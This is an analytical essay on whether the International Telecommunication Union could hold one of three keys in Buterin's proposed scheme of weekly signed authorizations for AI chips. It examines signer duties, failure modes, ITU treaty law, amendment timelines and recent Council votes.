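# Could the International Telecommunication Union Hold a Key to the World's AI Chips?

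## The proposed chip authorizations and what a signer must do

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Governments use it to share out radio frequencies and satellite orbits and to agree on the technical standards that let networks connect. It has no authority over AI chips. In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, suggested that the world's large AI machines should run only as long as three major international bodies sign an authorization every week. He did not name the bodies. The ITU is one candidate, and its suitability depends on what a signer would have to do.

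### How the scheme would work

Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) is a long essay on steering technology towards defence, and only a few paragraphs cover the chip scheme. He also discusses a milder rule, legal liability for the people who use, offer and build AI, and would support the chip scheme if convinced that liability was too weak. The scheme is meant to make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, a soft pause that would give people time to prepare. He thinks a year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacency. That ratio is rhetoric more than an estimate, and the scheme depends only on the weaker claim that a year or two of delay would be worth a lot if advanced AI began to do dangerous things.

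Manufacturers would build a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. The chip would let the machine keep running only if it received, in Buterin's words, "3/3 signatures once a week from major international bodies", at least one of them with no military affiliation. To make a cryptographic signature, each signer uses a secret key to compute, from a message, a code that nobody without the key could produce. The chip stores the matching public key, which can be used to check a signature but not to make one. A thief who took the machine apart would therefore find no secret key, and the power to keep it running would stay with whoever holds the three secret keys.

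The machine stops when signatures fail to arrive, rather than on command. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a design for AI hardware with built-in rules, explains that the owner controls what information reaches the device and could block a stop signal. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) applies the same principle to circuits. He proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks through each AI chip, each controlling a piece of the chip's essential logic. A block starts with an allowance of zero, adds to it on receiving a valid licence, subtracts one for every operation, and halts its piece of the chip when the allowance runs out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them.

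Each of Petrie's blocks generates a random number, and a licence is valid only for that number, so an owner can't reuse an old licence. This also lets the licensor approve one chip and refuse the next. Buterin wants to prevent that kind of selection, so his three signatures would be the same for every device and would keep all of them running. He adds that chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that anyone can read, so that signers couldn't give them privately to a favoured customer. He leaves open how a chip would distinguish this week's signatures from last week's. Without a random number from each device, it would probably need a clock or counter that its owner can't turn back.

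Buterin wants the signatures to be all-or-nothing because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and that any safety law a government passes will by default exempt its own military and the companies close to it. (The ITU's own treaties leave states free in their use of military radio.) A signature that works on every machine or on none leaves little room for such exemptions. He also objects to export controls, which he sees as based on trusting one's own side and distrusting the other, and would rather limit everybody equally. He expects the scheme to burden developers little until a pause, and thinks the nuisance of going online every week would discourage anyone from extending it to home computers.

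A pause would apply to every machine under the scheme, so a signer couldn't spare those that serve hospitals or punish only the company that caused the alarm. The pause also wouldn't start immediately. A signer who learned of a danger the day after signing couldn't revoke the signature, and the machines would run for most of another week. Buterin himself calls the scheme a stopgap, because whatever takes a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in five years.

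### Who might hold the keys

Off-switches for AI chips are now a fairly common proposal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements, six of which include either a kill-switch or a licence that the chip's operator must renew. The technical literature has much less on who should sign the authorizations. Koopmanschap and Barten set institutions aside as a separate subject. Petrie does too, apart from a footnote that mentions domestic regulators and the parties to an international agreement.

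Researchers who do discuss institutions tend to propose ones other than the ITU. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe periodic chip licences as a pause button. They also suggest a body to track chip-making equipment, modelled on the IAEA or its counterpart for chemical weapons. Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing global AI governance* proposes a new organisation to run a global registry of computing power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a scheme in which governments could sign for themselves,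 under a rule that requires signatures from either all of them or a majority.

None of the plans found so far gives the ITU a key. The closest is a 2024 CircleID blog post, *The UN's AI Leadership*, which says the ITU had just taken on a mandate to coordinate AI safety worldwide. The post compares this to proclaiming a monarch before powerful people who don't object, which is a weak sort of mandate. Coordinating safety work is also a much smaller job than deciding every week whether AI hardware may run.

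The main reason to consider the ITU is that it already exists. A new agency would have to recruit its members one by one, while the ITU already has nearly every country, including the United States and China. It is a civilian agency, so it would meet Buterin's condition that at least one of the three signers be civilian. It also already applies a binding treaty on the radio spectrum, which all countries share.

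### What a signer would do each week

Buterin describes the signature and little else. A body that had to supply one every week would have five tasks.

1. Receive evidence. Buterin's trigger for a pause is warning signs that near-superintelligent AI is starting to do things that risk catastrophe. AI companies, governments or independent testers would have to report such signs, and the signer would need staff who can distinguish a real warning from a mistaken or self-interested one.
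2. Decide. In an ordinary week the answer is yes and the decision is a formality. In a bad week a few people might have days to decide whether to stop most of the world's AI computing, while governments and companies press them from both sides.
3. Sign. Somebody with access to the secret key produces that week's signature, on equipment that outsiders can't reach.
4. Publish. The signature has to reach every machine before the previous one expires. Since it is the same for all of them, the signer can post it in public and needn't deal with each owner. For his own licences, Petrie suggests satellite links or even the physical delivery of storage devices as a fallback when networks fail.
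5. Hand over the key. Officials leave office. Their successors must gain control of the key with no gap in which nobody can sign, and without a copy staying behind in the wrong hands.

The first two tasks require political and scientific judgement. The other three are operational, like running a power station, where good work goes unnoticed but a short lapse affects everyone.

### How a signer could fail

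A signer can sign when it should refuse, refuse when it should sign, miss the deadline, or lose control of its key. Under the three-of-three rule, every signer must sign, so these failures have very unequal consequences. The table lists theft and destruction of the key separately because they have opposite effects.

| What goes wrong at one signer | Effect on the chips | What the other two signers can do |
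|---|---|---|
| It signs when it should refuse | They keep running, provided the others sign too | Either one can refuse, and the chips stop |
| It refuses when it should sign | They all stop when the current authorization expires | Nothing |
| It misses the deadline | They all stop when the current authorization expires | Nothing |
| A thief copies its key | None, because the thief still lacks two signatures | Either one can refuse, and the chips stop |
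| It destroys or loses its key | They all stop, for good unless they can accept a new key | Nothing |

A thief who steals one key cannot authorize anything alone, but can sign in weeks when the rightful holder refuses, which leaves only two signers with a working veto. A single missing signature blocks authorization, whether the signer withheld it on principle or a machine broke down.

Petrie lists both theft and destruction of keys as dangers for his own design. To prevent theft, he recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate, and the three-of-three rule already requires this. He also recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places in case keys are destroyed. The three-of-three rule increases that danger, because losing any one key is enough to block authorization. In his main design, the manufacturer hardwires the public keys into the chip to prevent tampering,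 so a scheme that copied this feature could not replace a lost key.

A missed deadline may be the most likely failure, since the chances of one add up over three signers and 52 weeks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists an unresponsive signatory among the major open questions for any joint control of this kind. A grace period of a few days would allow for a late signature, but it would also delay every genuine pause by the same number of days. A two-of-three rule would work with one signer absent, but a single alarmed body could no longer stop the chips, and two stolen keys would be enough to keep them running through a pause. The choice between the rules depends on whether an accidental stop or a failure to stop is worse, and Buterin's design treats the failure to stop as worse.

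This makes dependability very important in choosing signers. One signer that approves every request does little harm while the other two are alert, but it adds no safety, and three such signers would make the scheme useless. How similar the three are also matters, because if the same governments back all of them, the same pressure could sway all three in the same week.

### Whether today's chips could respond

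No AI chip on sale in late 2026 appears able to work this way. In April, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and placed built-in off-switches among those that still require research and development. Joint cryptographic control by several parties was rated speculative, the lowest class, because no prototype exists. Some of the parts exist. Nvidia's H100 carries keys fused in at manufacture and checks that its firmware has a valid signature, and Intel's On Demand product unlocks processor features by licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues think licensing through firmware could be ready within a year, but with low resistance to tampering. For more tamper-resistant hardware mechanisms, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development and four more years before enough chips have them. American policy is mostly about where chips are. On 30 November Nvidia said it would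 require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Chip Security Act, still a bill at the start of December according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, would oblige chipmakers to track advanced processors. It would not let anyone disable a smuggled one, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out. Congressman Bill Foster, who told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from booting, now plans a bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before it connects. That would bring the hardware closer to what Buterin needs, but a licence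 for each processor would also allow a government to choose among users, which his design tries to prevent.

### The ITU and the tests it would have to pass

The ITU was founded in 1865, 80 years before the United Nations, according to Digital Watch's *International Telecommunication Union*. It has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies, universities and civil society organisations, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). These other members may attend the ITU's highest conference as observers but cannot vote, as Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) explains. The ITU has three sectors. One deals with radio, and another helps developing countries build their networks. The third, ITU-T, writes technical standards called Recommendations, which are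 voluntary unless a state makes them law.

That highest conference is the Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years and gives each member state one vote. It elects the ITU's leaders, adopts its strategic and financial plans, and can amend its two basic treaties, the Constitution and the Convention. The most recent conference opened in Doha on 9 November 2026. Between conferences, the ITU Council of 48 elected member states governs the organisation. A separate binding treaty, the Radio Regulations, covers the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. The Radio Regulations Board, made up of twelve elected part-time experts, approves the rules for applying that treaty and considers appeals in disputes, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026). The Secretary-General, currently Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the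 United States, heads the organisation and its staff. Unlike the conference, the Council and the Board, she and the staff work every week of the year.

Measured against the signer's five tasks and the ways of failing at them, the ITU would have to pass seven tests:

- Legal power: do its treaties allow it to sign authorizations for AI chips, and if they don't, how could its member states change that?
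- Decision: which of its organs would answer yes or no each week, and could that organ answer in time?
- Independence: could the officials who hold the key refuse a powerful government, including their own?
- Acceptance: would the states that make and use most of the chips trust the ITU with a veto over them?
- Judgement of AI risk: does it have people who can recognise a real warning sign?
- Enforcement: what has it been able to do when a state ignores its rules?
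- Custody: could it keep a key secret and usable for years, and sign with it every single week?

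## How the ITU could be given the legal power to sign

The ITU needs permission from its members to hold a secret key and sign with it. Somebody must also legally require chipmakers to build hardware that stops without the signature, but that need not be the ITU. The United States, or any other country whose companies design or make AI chips, could do it by national law. Once the public key is in a chip, the chip needs the signature wherever its owner lives, even in a country that never agreed to the scheme. The ITU could therefore sign without any authority to command governments, although governments would probably want a treaty to settle who must install the hardware.

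### Whether AI chips are a telecommunication matter

The ITU's purposes are set out in Article 1 of its Constitution, which governments adopted in Geneva in 1992. They include improving "telecommunications of all kinds", helping developing countries, sharing out radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and spreading new telecommunication technologies to everyone. The ITU may make regulations and adopt resolutions, but only "concerning telecommunication matters". An annex defines telecommunication as any transmission, emission or reception of signals, or of "intelligence of any nature" (meaning information), by wire, radio, optical or other electromagnetic systems.

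A lawyer who favoured the scheme could find some support for it in the ITU Constitution. The weekly signature is a message that travels over networks. The chips in a large AI cluster also exchange signals by wire and optical fibre, which fits the wording of the definition of telecommunication. Article 1 also mentions measures for ensuring the safety of life "through the cooperation of telecommunication services".

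These arguments are weak, though. Sending a signature is telecommunication, but the decision to withhold one is about computing. A definition broad enough to cover signals between two chips would also cover signals between a keyboard and a laptop, and it's hard to believe that governments meant to put those under the ITU. If AI computing were telecommunication, the ITU would also have the task of extending its benefits to all the world's inhabitants, which would be hard to reconcile with a pause that cut it by 99%.

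Article 6 is narrower still. Members must apply the ITU's treaties, and make companies apply them, at telecommunication offices and stations that provide international services or could interfere with other countries' radio. A company that trains AI models in its own data centre generally does neither. So AI chips aren't plainly within the ITU's remit, and a government that disliked the scheme would have good grounds for calling it unlawful.

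### Amending the Constitution or the Convention

An amendment would remove that doubt by adding the signing of authorizations to Article 1, extending Article 6 to AI hardware, and naming the organ that decides. Any member state may propose an amendment under Article 55, but the proposal must reach the Secretary-General at least eight months before a Plenipotentiary Conference opens, and the Secretary-General must publish it at least six months before the opening.

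Adopting an amendment to the Constitution takes two-thirds of all accredited delegations with the right to vote, so abstaining or leaving the room has the same effect as voting no. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) reports that 179 member states attended in Doha. If all of them had been able to vote, an amendment would have needed 120 votes. Amending the Convention, which holds more of the ITU's working rules, takes only a majority of the delegations. But the Constitution prevails wherever the two conflict, so a power over chips granted only in the Convention would be open to the same challenge as before.

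It is too late to use the Doha conference for this. ITU's *Virtual training on preparation of proposals for PP-26* (2026), a guide for delegates, gave 9 November as the opening date, so proposed amendments were due by 9 March. The Internet Society had expected no treaty changes, and accounts of the outcome support this. TelecomTalk's *ITU Members Confirm India as Host of the 2030 Plenipotentiary Conference* describes strategic and financial plans, elections and programmes of work, but no amendment. The marginal notes in the ITU's published text of the Constitution record changes from the conferences of 1994, 1998, 2002, 2006 and 2010, and none since.

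India will host the next conference in 2030. Doha left the exact dates open, and under the Convention (ITU (1992)) the ITU Council fixes them with the agreement of a majority of member states. If the conference opens in November, as in Doha, an amendment would have roughly this calendar:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2030 | The proposal reaches the Secretary-General |
| May 2030 | The Secretary-General has published it for all member states |
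| November 2030 | The conference votes |
| January 2032 | The amendment takes effect among the states that have ratified it by then |
| After January 2032 | Other states join as they ratify |

The conference chooses the date on which an amendment takes effect. The interval in the table is assumed to be the same as for the amendments adopted in November 2006, which took effect on 1 January 2008 (UK Government, 2016).

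Ratification is the weak point of this route, because an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, and they can take as long as they like. Britain published those 2006 amendments for Parliament eight years after they had taken effect elsewhere. It took 19 years to publish the 1998 amendments in its Treaty Series, which contains the treaties that bind the country (UK Government, 2017). The delays look more like indifference than opposition, since the amendments were mostly about how the ITU runs itself. An amendment about AI chips would get far more attention, which could either speed up ratification or prevent it.

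Before the 2014 conference, an ITU working group drafted a "stable Constitution", with the remaining provisions in a second document that states would not have to ratify. This reform might have made later changes easier, but it seems to have failed, since members still ratify the Constitution and the Convention together.

On this schedule, the ITU would get its new power in early 2032, about two years after the time when Buterin expected laptops to make his stopgap obsolete. But the hardware may not be ready sooner. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant chips would be ready in 2032 at the earliest if work starts now.

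In an emergency the members could move faster. Article 8 allows an extraordinary Plenipotentiary Conference on a restricted agenda if two-thirds of the 194 members (130) ask for one or approve a proposal from the Council. If they did this early in 2027, the conference could meet late that year, even with eight months' notice. With the same interval for ratification, the amendment could take effect around the start of 2029. Getting 130 governments to agree to the conference would be about as hard as getting them to agree to the amendment.

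### A Plenipotentiary resolution

The conference can adopt a resolution by a simple majority of the delegations voting, though it usually works by consensus, and the resolution takes effect without ratification. Article 4 of the Constitution lists the ITU's legal instruments: the Constitution itself, the Convention, the Radio Regulations and the International Telecommunication Regulations (a short treaty on international services). Resolutions, which aren't on the list, direct the ITU's own organs and staff. They can urge governments to act but can't oblige them to.

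This may hinder a signer less than it seems. If the chipmaking countries required the hardware under their own laws, the ITU would need only an instruction from its members to create a key, keep it safe and publish a signature every week. A resolution could give the Secretary-General that instruction and set aside money for the work.

A conference resolution could not widen Article 1, so a hostile government could still argue that the ITU was acting outside its purposes. A later conference could also withdraw the instruction by the same simple majority. That would be routine for most ITU programmes, but under the three-of-three rule it would stop every chip in the scheme unless the chips could accept a replacement signer. The resolution would therefore need to provide for a long handover, though no conference can prevent the next one from cancelling that provision.

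The Council can act only within the powers that a conference has delegated to it, and in Doha governments' agreement on AI covered secure and interoperable use, standards and skills. The next ordinary chance for a resolution is in 2030, so timing is again a problem.

### New binding regulations

The Radio Regulations and the International Telecommunication Regulations bind all member states, and governments revise them at world conferences rather than at the Plenipotentiary Conference. This route has an advantage over an amendment, because under Article 54 a government can become bound by a revision without taking any action.

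A conference adopts a revision and sets a date for it to take effect. From that date, the revision binds every state that has notified its consent. A state that signed the revision but hasn't yet notified its consent applies it provisionally, unless it objected when it signed. If the state then stays silent for 36 months, the treaty treats it as having consented, even if it would have taken 19 years to ratify an amendment.

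The procedure doesn't help against a government that is paying attention, because that government can refuse to sign, object to provisional application, or sign with a reservation (a statement that exempts it from part of the text). The United States and China would pay attention to a rule that could stop their AI industries.

There is also no obvious place to put the rule. Article 4 names two sets of regulations, which world conferences can revise, but there is no mention of a power to create a third. The next conference on the Radio Regulations is in 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Global Cooperation Needed to Manage Space Resources, Says ITU Chief*, but those regulations cover radio waves, not chips in data centres. The International Telecommunication Regulations are a slightly better fit. An expert group has been reviewing them and delivered ITU's *Final Report by the Chair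 of EG-ITRs* (2026) in March, but the last conference to revise them, in Dubai in 2012, split the membership. Every revision must also conform to the Constitution, so the doubt about Article 1 would apply to a rule in either set.

### A separate treaty, and the precedent of the Space Protocol

A group of states could instead write their own treaty, require their chipmakers to install the hardware, and invite the ITU to do the signing. Article 42 reserves members' right to make special arrangements on telecommunication matters that don't concern members in general. A halt to most of the world's AI computing would concern all members, so the treaty would fit that article badly, but states hardly need the ITU's permission to make a treaty about computers. They would choose their own voting rule and timetable, and the treaty would bind only the states that ratified it. The ITU's members would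 still have to accept the job, and they have considered a similar outside job before, involving satellites.

The Cape Town Convention of 2001 helps lenders finance expensive equipment that moves across borders. A lender registers its claim on an aircraft, for example, in an international registry, and the earliest registered claim takes priority. The Space Protocol, adopted in Berlin in March 2012, would extend this system to satellites and their parts. A registrar would run the registry around the clock. A Supervisory Authority would appoint and dismiss the registrar, approve its rules and set its fees. The International Institute for the Unification of Private Law (UNIDROIT), an intergovernmental body in Rome that drafts commercial treaties, hoped the ITU would become the Supervisory Authority.

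The ITU's officials were keen. In a report for the 2018 Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU (2018) recalled that the Secretary-General had urged the Council in 2011 not to let the opportunity pass, and had promised that fees would cover the cost. Governments were more cautious, and asked about money, liability, the ITU's immunity, and whether supervising a registry of loans was related to the purposes in its Constitution. China, Japan and the United States sent comments in 2014. That year's Plenipotentiary Conference made no decision and told the Council to keep monitoring the matter. In 2015 some councillors complained that the conference had sent their question back. By then a majority of the Council wanted the ITU to accept the role. In 2016 nobody objected in principle, but several councillors thought it was too early because there was still no registrar.

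The Council finally recommended terms in 2017. If the conference accepted the role, the ITU could give it up at any time if it conflicted with the ITU's own treaties, which would prevail over the protocol. The appointment would last for a limited period, perhaps four years, and would lapse unless the ITU expressly renewed it. UNIDROIT had no objection, but pointed out that the protocol might not be in force by 2022, when the first term would be up for review.

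The 2018 conference didn't accept the role. UNIDROIT (2021) told a United Nations committee on space law that the ITU's secretariat had strongly supported accepting it, and that the ITU had said it would reconsider in 2022 if invited again. UNIDROIT didn't say why the conference hadn't accepted, and by 2021 it was looking at other organisations. It is unclear whether anyone renewed the invitation in 2022. UNIDROIT's *Implementation and status of the Space Protocol* (2026) doesn't mention the ITU. It lists one state that has joined, Paraguay, and four that have signed but not ratified. The protocol needs ten states to join before it takes effect, so it still isn't in force 14 years after it was adopted in Berlin.

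The most likely explanation is that the ITU's members saw no point in supervising a registry that didn't exist, under a treaty that almost nobody had joined. Doubts about the mandate slowed them down, but by 2016 they no longer objected in principle. The protocol also can't enter into force until the Supervisory Authority certifies that the registry works, but the ITU, the most likely candidate for that role, was waiting for the treaty before taking it on. A chip treaty could get stuck in the same way if governments won't ratify until they know who will sign, and the ITU won't sign until they ratify. The Berlin conference partly anticipated this problem by creating a commission to act as supervisor in the meantime, and a chip treaty would need a provisional signer too.

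The aircraft registry has fared better. According to a UNIDROIT presentation on the space registry, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, agreed in principle to supervise the aircraft registry. It has done so since the registry opened in March 2006. The registry recorded its millionth registration in 2019, and 80 states had joined its protocol by 2021. So a UN agency can take on a job that an outside treaty creates, at least when airlines, lenders and governments all want the treaty.

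Even the aircraft registry is a modest precedent, because its supervisor oversees a contractor that records claims and can't ground any aircraft by declining to act. The terms that the Council wanted for the space registry would also be dangerous for a signer. UNIDROIT could look for another supervisor if the ITU gave up the registry, but the chips would stop within about a week if the ITU gave up a key or let a four-year term lapse while members argued over renewal.

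### Clauses that leave governments the last word

Under Article 34 a government may cut off private telecommunications that it considers dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws. Article 35 lets it suspend all international telecommunication, or only certain kinds, whether incoming, outgoing or in transit, as long as it immediately tells the other members. These rights threaten Buterin's design less than they would other binding schemes that depend on a message, because a government that blocked the authorization at its border would stop its own AI chips. It therefore couldn't use the right to escape a pause. It might delay the signature on its way to a neighbour, but a short public message can usually be sent by another route. The more serious risk is that a signer wouldn't receive the evidence it needs, since a government could lawfully cut off an engineer trying to warn the ITU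 about a dangerous AI system.

Article 48 is a bigger obstacle because it lets member states "retain their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations". These installations must still help ships and aircraft in distress, avoid harmful interference and follow the rules on frequencies, but only as far as possible, and each government judges for itself what is possible. When they carry public traffic, they must generally comply with the rules for that traffic.

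Buterin's all-or-nothing signature is meant to do nearly the opposite. Article 48 covers radio installations, not chips, so a government that had signed a treaty on AI hardware couldn't simply invoke it. But it does show the terms on which governments have been willing to join the ITU, and their defence ministries would presumably ask for the same freedom over military AI. Granting it would undo the scheme's main purpose, because chips that the hardware law exempted for military use would never need the signature, even if it stayed all-or-nothing for all other chips.

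Members have recently tried to deal with misuse of the military exemption, with limited results. Their Resolution 216 of 2022 concerns military use of radio frequencies that doesn't comply with the rules. A state that disagrees with a decision of the Radio Regulations Board may appeal to the next world radio conference, and until then the decision has no effect (Franzoso 2023, *ITU Resolution 216 (2022) Art. 9 and the “Third Way”*). Because those conferences normally meet every three to four years, such an appeal against a refusal to sign would outlast the whole soft pause.

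The rules on disputes are also loose. Under Article 56, members may settle a disagreement about the treaties by negotiation, through diplomatic channels or by any other method they agree on. If they don't use any of these, a party may turn to arbitration. Settlement is compulsory only between states that have joined a separate optional protocol. Article 56 covers only disputes between governments, so a state that thought the ITU had wrongly refused to sign could not use it to challenge the refusal, let alone get an answer within a week.

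Any state may also leave the ITU on a year's notice. Leaving would matter less than it does with an ordinary treaty, because the government would still own chips that need the ITU's signature. It could avoid the lock only by replacing those chips or by having bought ones without it in the first place. Governments that understood this would have good reason to fight over the hardware at the start, when refusing it is still easy.

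### What the ITU already has

The ITU does, however, start with 194 members under a working treaty, a valuable advantage given that the Space Protocol started with none and gained one in 14 years. Article 31 gives the ITU the legal capacity it needs to perform its functions in each member's territory, so it could presumably buy secure equipment or hire a contractor to guard a key without founding a new body. The least demanding legal path would use the existing treaty. The ITU would accept the key through a Plenipotentiary resolution, and the chipmaking countries would pass laws requiring the hardware. This path needs no ratification at the ITU. The doubt about Article 1 would matter only if a member raised it, but one probably would, given how large the power is.

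The ITU also has immunity under existing agreements, and in the talks on the Space Protocol it insisted that supervising the registry must not reduce that immunity or subject the ITU to any national law or court. A signer would need the same protection. Otherwise, a company facing a pause could ask a judge to order the ITU to sign, and the first court to act would control the veto. But immunity would also mean that a hospital or business whose machines stopped because the ITU carelessly missed a deadline couldn't sue it. The Space Protocol deals with this problem by making the registrar liable for errors and requiring it to carry insurance. A contractor that held the ITU's key could be liable in the same way, but it's doubtful that any insurer would cover the losses from a week without most of the world's AI computing.

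## Who would decide each week: one state, one vote

A resolution giving the ITU a key would also have to say who decides whether to sign. That could be the Plenipotentiary Conference, the Council, the Secretary-General, or a small board of experts like the Radio Regulations Board. The members could also adopt a fixed rule that staff sign every week unless a stated condition holds.

About 209 signatures are due between one conference and the next, so the members must also settle what happens in a week without a decision. An adjournment stops the chips if the organ in charge has to approve each signature, but they keep running if it has given a standing instruction to sign. The ITU's organs meet rarely and argue at length, so this default could matter more than the choice of organ.

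| Who decides | Speed | Exposure to pressure | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenipotentiary Conference | Sits for three weeks every four years | Spread over up to 194 governments | Strongest, since every member can vote |
| ITU Council | One ordinary session a year | High, since its members are governments | Strong, since all the members elect it |
| Secretary-General | Any day | High, since there is only one person to persuade | Members elect her, but to run an organisation |
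| Expert board | Four meetings a year, or more if it needs them | Moderate, since twelve people share it | Members elect the experts, who then answer to no government |
| Fixed rule | Immediate | Low on the day, high while governments write the rule | As good as that of the organ that adopted it |

### What the present rules allow

Under the ITU's Constitution, a member state loses its one vote at the Plenipotentiary Conference while its unpaid contributions equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two years. A government could therefore lose its say over the signature while its chips still needed the signature. The conference can write a signer's instructions, but it meets too rarely to carry them out itself. If signatures fell due on Sundays, the Doha conference, which ran from 9 to 27 November, could have dealt with two of the 209 weekly signatures.

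The Council's 2026 session ran from 28 April to 8 May, which included one Sunday. Under the *Convention of the International Telecommunication Union*, the Council can make decisions only in session, but during a session it may agree to settle "any specific issue" by correspondence. Members might use this exception to vote online every week until the following spring, although the wording suggests one question rather than 52. The Convention also asks governments to send telecommunication officials where possible, and those officials would know more about spectrum than about AI. They vote on behalf of their governments, so they normally take instructions from their capitals.

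The Council may entrust the Secretary-General with further functions. She also chairs the Coordination Committee, whose other members are her deputy and the directors of the three sectors' offices. In exceptional circumstances, she may decide a matter without the support of a majority of the committee if it is too urgent to wait for the next Council session, but she must promptly give the Council's members her reasons in writing. This is the nearest thing to an emergency power in the ITU's treaties. But the committee deals with matters such as administration, finance and external relations, so the power would be unlikely to cover AI chips without a new mandate. The Constitution forbids her to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence her, but a government that ignored the ban would need to pressure only one person.

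A board modelled on the Radio Regulations Board would divide that pressure among twelve people. Its members serve as individuals, and the Constitution describes them as "custodians of an international public trust". The ITU covers their travel, subsistence and insurance but pays them no salary, so most of them presumably depend on another employer. The Board normally meets up to four times a year, for up to five days each time, but it may add meetings and work remotely. At least eight members must attend, and if they can't agree unanimously, a decision needs eight votes, so five members can block any decision. If the board had to approve each signature, those five could stop the chips. If it had given a standing instruction to sign, they could block its withdrawal and keep the chips running, even if the other seven saw a serious danger.

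The Board's rule that members must stay out of decisions directly concerning their own country's administration would be hard to copy. It works well enough when two countries argue about a satellite, but a decision to authorize every machine or none would affect every country with AI chips. A strict reading of the rule would exclude nearly every member, starting with the American and Chinese ones. A looser rule would let an American member vote on whether to halt the American AI industry.

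A fixed rule for when the ITU refuses to sign would avoid the weekly vote. The ITU might refuse after formal warnings from two national testing institutes, for example, or after a vote of the Council. Governments would gain little by lobbying on the day, so they would lobby earlier, over the rule's wording. They would also have to describe a danger before anyone had seen it. If they described it too narrowly, the ITU would keep signing during an emergency, and the next ordinary conference could be years away. Someone would have to interpret a description loose enough to cover surprises, so the decision would again depend on a person's judgment.

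### The vote for Shanghai

In June 2025 the Council had to choose a host for the 2027 radio conference, and the United States and China disagreed. Rwanda and China had offered to host. Rwanda withdrew, and on the day the session opened the United States proposed Geneva or an unnamed American city, according to *ITU Council decides on the venue for the 2027 World Radiocommunication Conference* (2025), an account from the RCC, the regional telecommunications body to which Russia belongs.

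ITU's *Summary Record of the Sixth Plenary Meeting* (2025) reports the arguments made on 25 June, when the dispute came to a head. The American councillor said his government had expected to support Rwanda and could not support China, and that Geneva should remain the fallback. China's councillor replied that the two delegations had already held six rounds of talks, that the American offer was late and named no city, and that the United States was bullying the other members. She moved to close the debate and asked for secret ballots. Italy's councillor moved to postpone the debate instead. ITU's Legal Counsel advised that the motion to postpone took precedence, and it passed on a show of hands by 16 votes to 13, with 9 abstentions and 10 members not taking part.

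The postponement lasted a day. On 26 June the Council closed the debate by 24 votes to 16 in a secret ballot requested by China, Cuba and Tanzania. In a second secret ballot it chose Shanghai by 25 votes to 17, with five abstentions and one invalid paper, according to ITU's *Summary Record of the Seventh Plenary Meeting* (2025). Abstentions and invalid papers don't count towards the total, so Shanghai needed 22 votes to win.

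The Legal Counsel twice reminded participants that nobody may film a secret vote. The ITU's record does not identify a culprit, but industry observers accused China of filming and of heavy-handed tactics, according to Communications Daily's *US Expected to Seek Reversal of Vote Approving China* (2025). If they were right, the secret ballot may have protected governments that depend on China less than intended.

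The United States, Italy and Canada challenged the decision, according to the consultancy Access Partnership (2025). Opponents had a second chance anyway, because the Convention requires a majority of member states to agree to the place of a world conference. The ITU consulted all 194 by correspondence. At least half had to take part; otherwise there would have been a second round, which would have counted however few replied. In October, RCC's *The next World Radiocommunication Conference and Radiocommunication Assembly* (2025) reported that 147 states had taken part, with 108 for Shanghai, 12 against and 27 abstaining. Opponents had cast 40% of the votes for and against in the Council but only 10% in the consultation, though by then governments were confirming a decision rather than choosing between offers.

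The show of hands is the most troubling of these votes for a signer. Sixteen governments, a third of the Council, postponed the decision without having to defeat the Chinese bid. If the Council had to approve every signature, a group that size could stop the world's AI chips by winning a motion to postpone on the day of the deadline. The whole membership would be too slow to make the weekly decision instead, because 17 weeks passed between the Council's vote and the news of the members' answer.

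### The Gulf resolution

The Council can agree faster when few members object. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began striking Iran, and Iran retaliated against infrastructure across the Gulf, according to The New Arab's *UN to assess Iranian attacks on Middle East telecoms* (2026). The six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) and Jordan raised Iran's attacks at the ITU Council's spring session. Their submission (GCC member states and Jordan, 2026) listed data centres, submarine cable landing stations and satellite earth stations among the targets.

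The Council adopted their resolution by consensus on 1 May, the fourth day of the session. ITU's *Resolution 1436* (2026) condemns Iran's "widespread unlawful targeting" of civilian objects in Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. It instructs the directors of the three sector offices to monitor the attacks and assess their impact. It also instructs the Secretary-General to give a damage assessment to the Council's last meeting of the year and to the Doha conference. The Emirati state news agency, WAM (2026), called it the first ITU resolution to clearly condemn attacks on civilian telecommunications.

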